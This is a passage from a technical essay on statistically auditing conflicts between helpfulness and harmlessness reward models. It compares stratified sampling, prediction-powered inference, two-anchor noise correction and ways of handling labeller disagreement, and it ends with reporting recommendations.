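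Labelling only flagged pairs would lose that protection. It can show that 15.6% of the flags are real, so at least 6% of all pairs are conflicts. But the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 66%, depending on how many of the other 6,000 pairs conflict. Labelling all 4,000 flagged pairs wouldn't narrow this range. In the example, the 25 conflicts in the unflagged sample imply about 375 unflagged conflicts in the whole set (interval about 230 to 520), which is more than a third of all real conflicts.

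Because the labellers rank each pair on both objectives, the developer can also use the same 800 pairs to measure how often each reward model is right, as long as the two groups are again weighted by 40% and 60%. This can replace a separate accuracy test if the developer can't afford one, but the results come too late to help choose the models.

### Prediction-powered inference

The sampling design belongs to a family of methods for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general form. For an average, it is

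estimate = average prediction over all pairs − average of (prediction − label) over the labelled pairs

The second term is called the rectifier because it measures the predictions' average error and removes it. In a conflict audit, the prediction is 1 for a flagged pair and 0 for an unflagged one, and the label is 1 for a real conflict and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 40%. In a random sample of 800 labelled pairs, about 320 (40%) would be flagged and about 80 (10%) would be conflicts, so the rectifier is 30 points, and subtracting it from the average prediction gives an estimate of 10%.

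Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is valid in large samples regardless of which model made the predictions. The labelled pairs must come from the same population as the rest, and the reward models must not have trained on them. The method is similar to the difference estimator, an older technique from survey statistics.

A valid interval can still be wide. Its width depends mainly on how much the prediction minus the label varies from pair to pair. With two 75% models, that variance is 0.285, while the variance of the labels alone is 0.09, so including the flags makes the estimate less precise than using only the labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. In this example the best λ is about 0.09, which gives the flags almost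 no weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the correction that estimates the real conflict rate from the flag rate and measured error rates. The paper studies language models that judge answers, but its variance formulas apply to any yes-or-no label. The next table uses those formulas in a calculation that isn't in the paper, with 10,000 pairs, 800 labels and a real conflict rate of 10%. The last row uses the calculation from the previous section.

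| Method | Margin of error with two 75% models (points) | With two 97% models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction, with error rates measured on the 800 pairs | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Human labels only, from a random sample | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| *PPI++* | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 400 flagged and 400 unflagged pairs | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The correction does badly with the weak models because their J is only 0.25. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction.

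In the table, with two 75% models, the 800 labels from the two groups are as precise as about 850 labels from a random sample. With two 97% models, they are as precise as about 3,600. A developer who has weak models and only wants the overall rate could therefore do almost as well by labeling a random sample. The flags are more useful for collecting examples, since 800 flagged pairs would contain about 125 real conflicts, compared with about 80 in 800 random pairs.

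*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory for sampling in groups. The method divides the data into groups in advance, applies the rectifier within each, and weights the results by group size. The simplest case is labelling flagged and unflagged pairs separately. There, every pair in a group has the same prediction, so the predictions cancel out and the group's estimate is the average of its human labels.

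With Fisch and colleagues' version, the developer could also use the models' conflict probabilities as predictions within each group, or split the groups further by topic. The researchers expect the largest gains when the automatic rater is better on some kinds of input than on others, which is likely for a harmlessness model that was trained on many attacks and few recipes.

They also work out that a group should get more labels if it is larger or if its labels vary more. In the example, the flagged group is smaller but its labels vary more, and the two effects cancel exactly, so an even split is best. An even split is also best for any pair of models whose flags are equally likely to be wrong on conflicts and non-conflicts. Real models probably don't meet that condition, and a small first round of labels would show how to divide the rest.

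### Removing noise from the outside judgement

A developer can use labels for the two-group sample to estimate how many conflicts there are. To find out whether the helpfulness and harmlessness models make related errors, the developer also needs an anchor, meaning a reference to compare the models against. Noise in the anchor can be mistaken for errors in the models.

Afrin and Shihab's two-anchor method removes this noise. For each response, the developer separately subtracts each anchor's value from the reward model's score, which leaves the model's error minus that anchor's error. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the model's, the two differences have only the model's error in common, so their covariance across many responses is the variance of that error.

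In a simulation where the true figure was 0.625, a single anchor gave 0.87 when the variance of its noise was 0.25, and 1.63 when the variance was 1. Two anchors gave 0.62 at every noise level. Afrin and Shihab built independent anchor errors into the simulation, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether anchor errors are independent in practice.

The method was developed for several judges of one objective. With two objectives, the developer needs two anchors for each, which could mean four labellers or groups of labellers whose mistakes are unrelated.

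Finding such anchors is the main difficulty. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models, based on Llama and Mistral. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time when there was one. The correlation between them was 0.42 on these problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors with independent errors should correlate positively, because both partly measure the response's true quality. The negative correlation suggests that the assumption fails on the kind of prompt where value conflicts arise.

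An exact checker is a better anchor, but it exists for few tasks and isn't always informative. In a programming test, every response from the small language model failed the checks, so the checker gave them all the same result. No comparable checker exists for harmlessness, where both anchors would probably have to be people.

Low precision is the audit's other limitation. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed upper bound on the error variance and tested it on GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the bound useless. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

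That figure is for a guarantee that assumes almost nothing except that the scores stay within a known range. A rough estimate needs much less data. If all the errors follow bell curves and the anchors are as noisy as the reward models, about 400 responses would be enough to estimate the correlation between two models' errors to within roughly 0.2. (This is a standard calculation, not one from the paper.) That estimate would distinguish errors that strongly hide conflicts from errors that strongly create false ones, but it would miss a small shared bias, which optimization can still exploit.

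### When labellers disagree about the conflict itself

One objection is that people also disagree about whether values conflict, so the audit only replaces one unreliable measure with another. Considerable evidence supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.27 and 0.39 for overall preferences in two datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

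Judging a conflict may be harder still, because it takes two rankings. Annotators in Dai and colleagues' study agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. If disagreements on the two objectives were unrelated, two annotators would agree on whether a pair conflicts just 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Disagreements probably cluster on the same difficult pairs, which would raise the figure, but the problem is still serious.

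*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. A majority vote, for example, gives each pair a single label, but it discards the disagreement, and the developer needs to know why people disagreed to decide what to do.

Suppose the disagreement comes from carelessness. If 10% of pairs are real conflicts and each labeller is wrong 5% of the time, each will report conflicts in 14% of pairs. If two labellers independently label the same pairs, they will disagree on 9.5% of them. The developer can use that figure to work out the 5% error rate and correct the 14% back to 10%.

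The same 14% and 9.5% could also come from labellers who make no mistakes but disagree about how much risk an adult may take with her own medicine. The correction would then be wrong, because there would be no error to remove. This case may be common, since taste or an unclear task influenced more than 75% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined.

Asking the same people again some weeks later would help separate the two cases, since a careless error is less likely to recur than a considered opinion. Written reasons and sharper definitions would also help. If labellers disagree because only some of them count bluntness as harm, the developer can decide whether it counts.

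For the disagreement that remains, the audit should report how many people see a conflict in each pair, which requires labels from people who each judge both objectives. An average across all pairs isn't enough, because it would be 10% whether everyone sees a conflict in one pair out of ten or one person in ten sees a conflict in every pair. The first case points to particular requests that need a decision, and the second to a minority with a different idea of harm.

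The objection limits the audit to measuring conflict as a stated group of people judges it under a stated definition. The human labels are still useful because, without them, a developer can't tell whether a flag reflects anybody's values or only a reward model's bias against long answers.

### Reporting the result

The report should give the flag rate, the conflict rates among flagged and unflagged pairs, and the combined conflict rate, all with intervals. The separate rates are needed because a combined rate of 10% can come from accurate flags or from nearly useless ones. If several pairs come from the same prompt, they aren't independent, and intervals that assume they are will be too narrow. Fiedler computes intervals by bootstrapping (recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the data) and matches the resampling to how the data were collected. For this audit, that means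 resampling whole prompts.

The developer should also use an exact confidence interval for the unflagged pairs, because the usual formula is unreliable when counts are small. With two 97% accurate models, a sample of 400 unflagged pairs would contain only about three real conflicts. Even if labellers found none, up to about 0.7% of the unflagged pairs could still be conflicts.

Comparing two policies takes more labels than describing one. If each policy's conflict rate has a margin of error of 2 points and the samples are independent, the difference between them has a margin of almost 3 points, so the audit couldn't distinguish rates of 10% and 12%. Using the same prompts for both policies may narrow this margin. Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J for both policies before applying error rates estimated from one policy's labeled responses to the other. The developer shouldn't reuse the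 error rates if the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, and reusing them may still be wrong if it includes zero, because a small sample can easily miss a difference.

Finally, the developer should record the exact version of every model and the settings used to generate the responses. Afrin and Shihab loaded their reward models by name without recording the versions, and they acknowledge that nobody can now determine which ones they ran.
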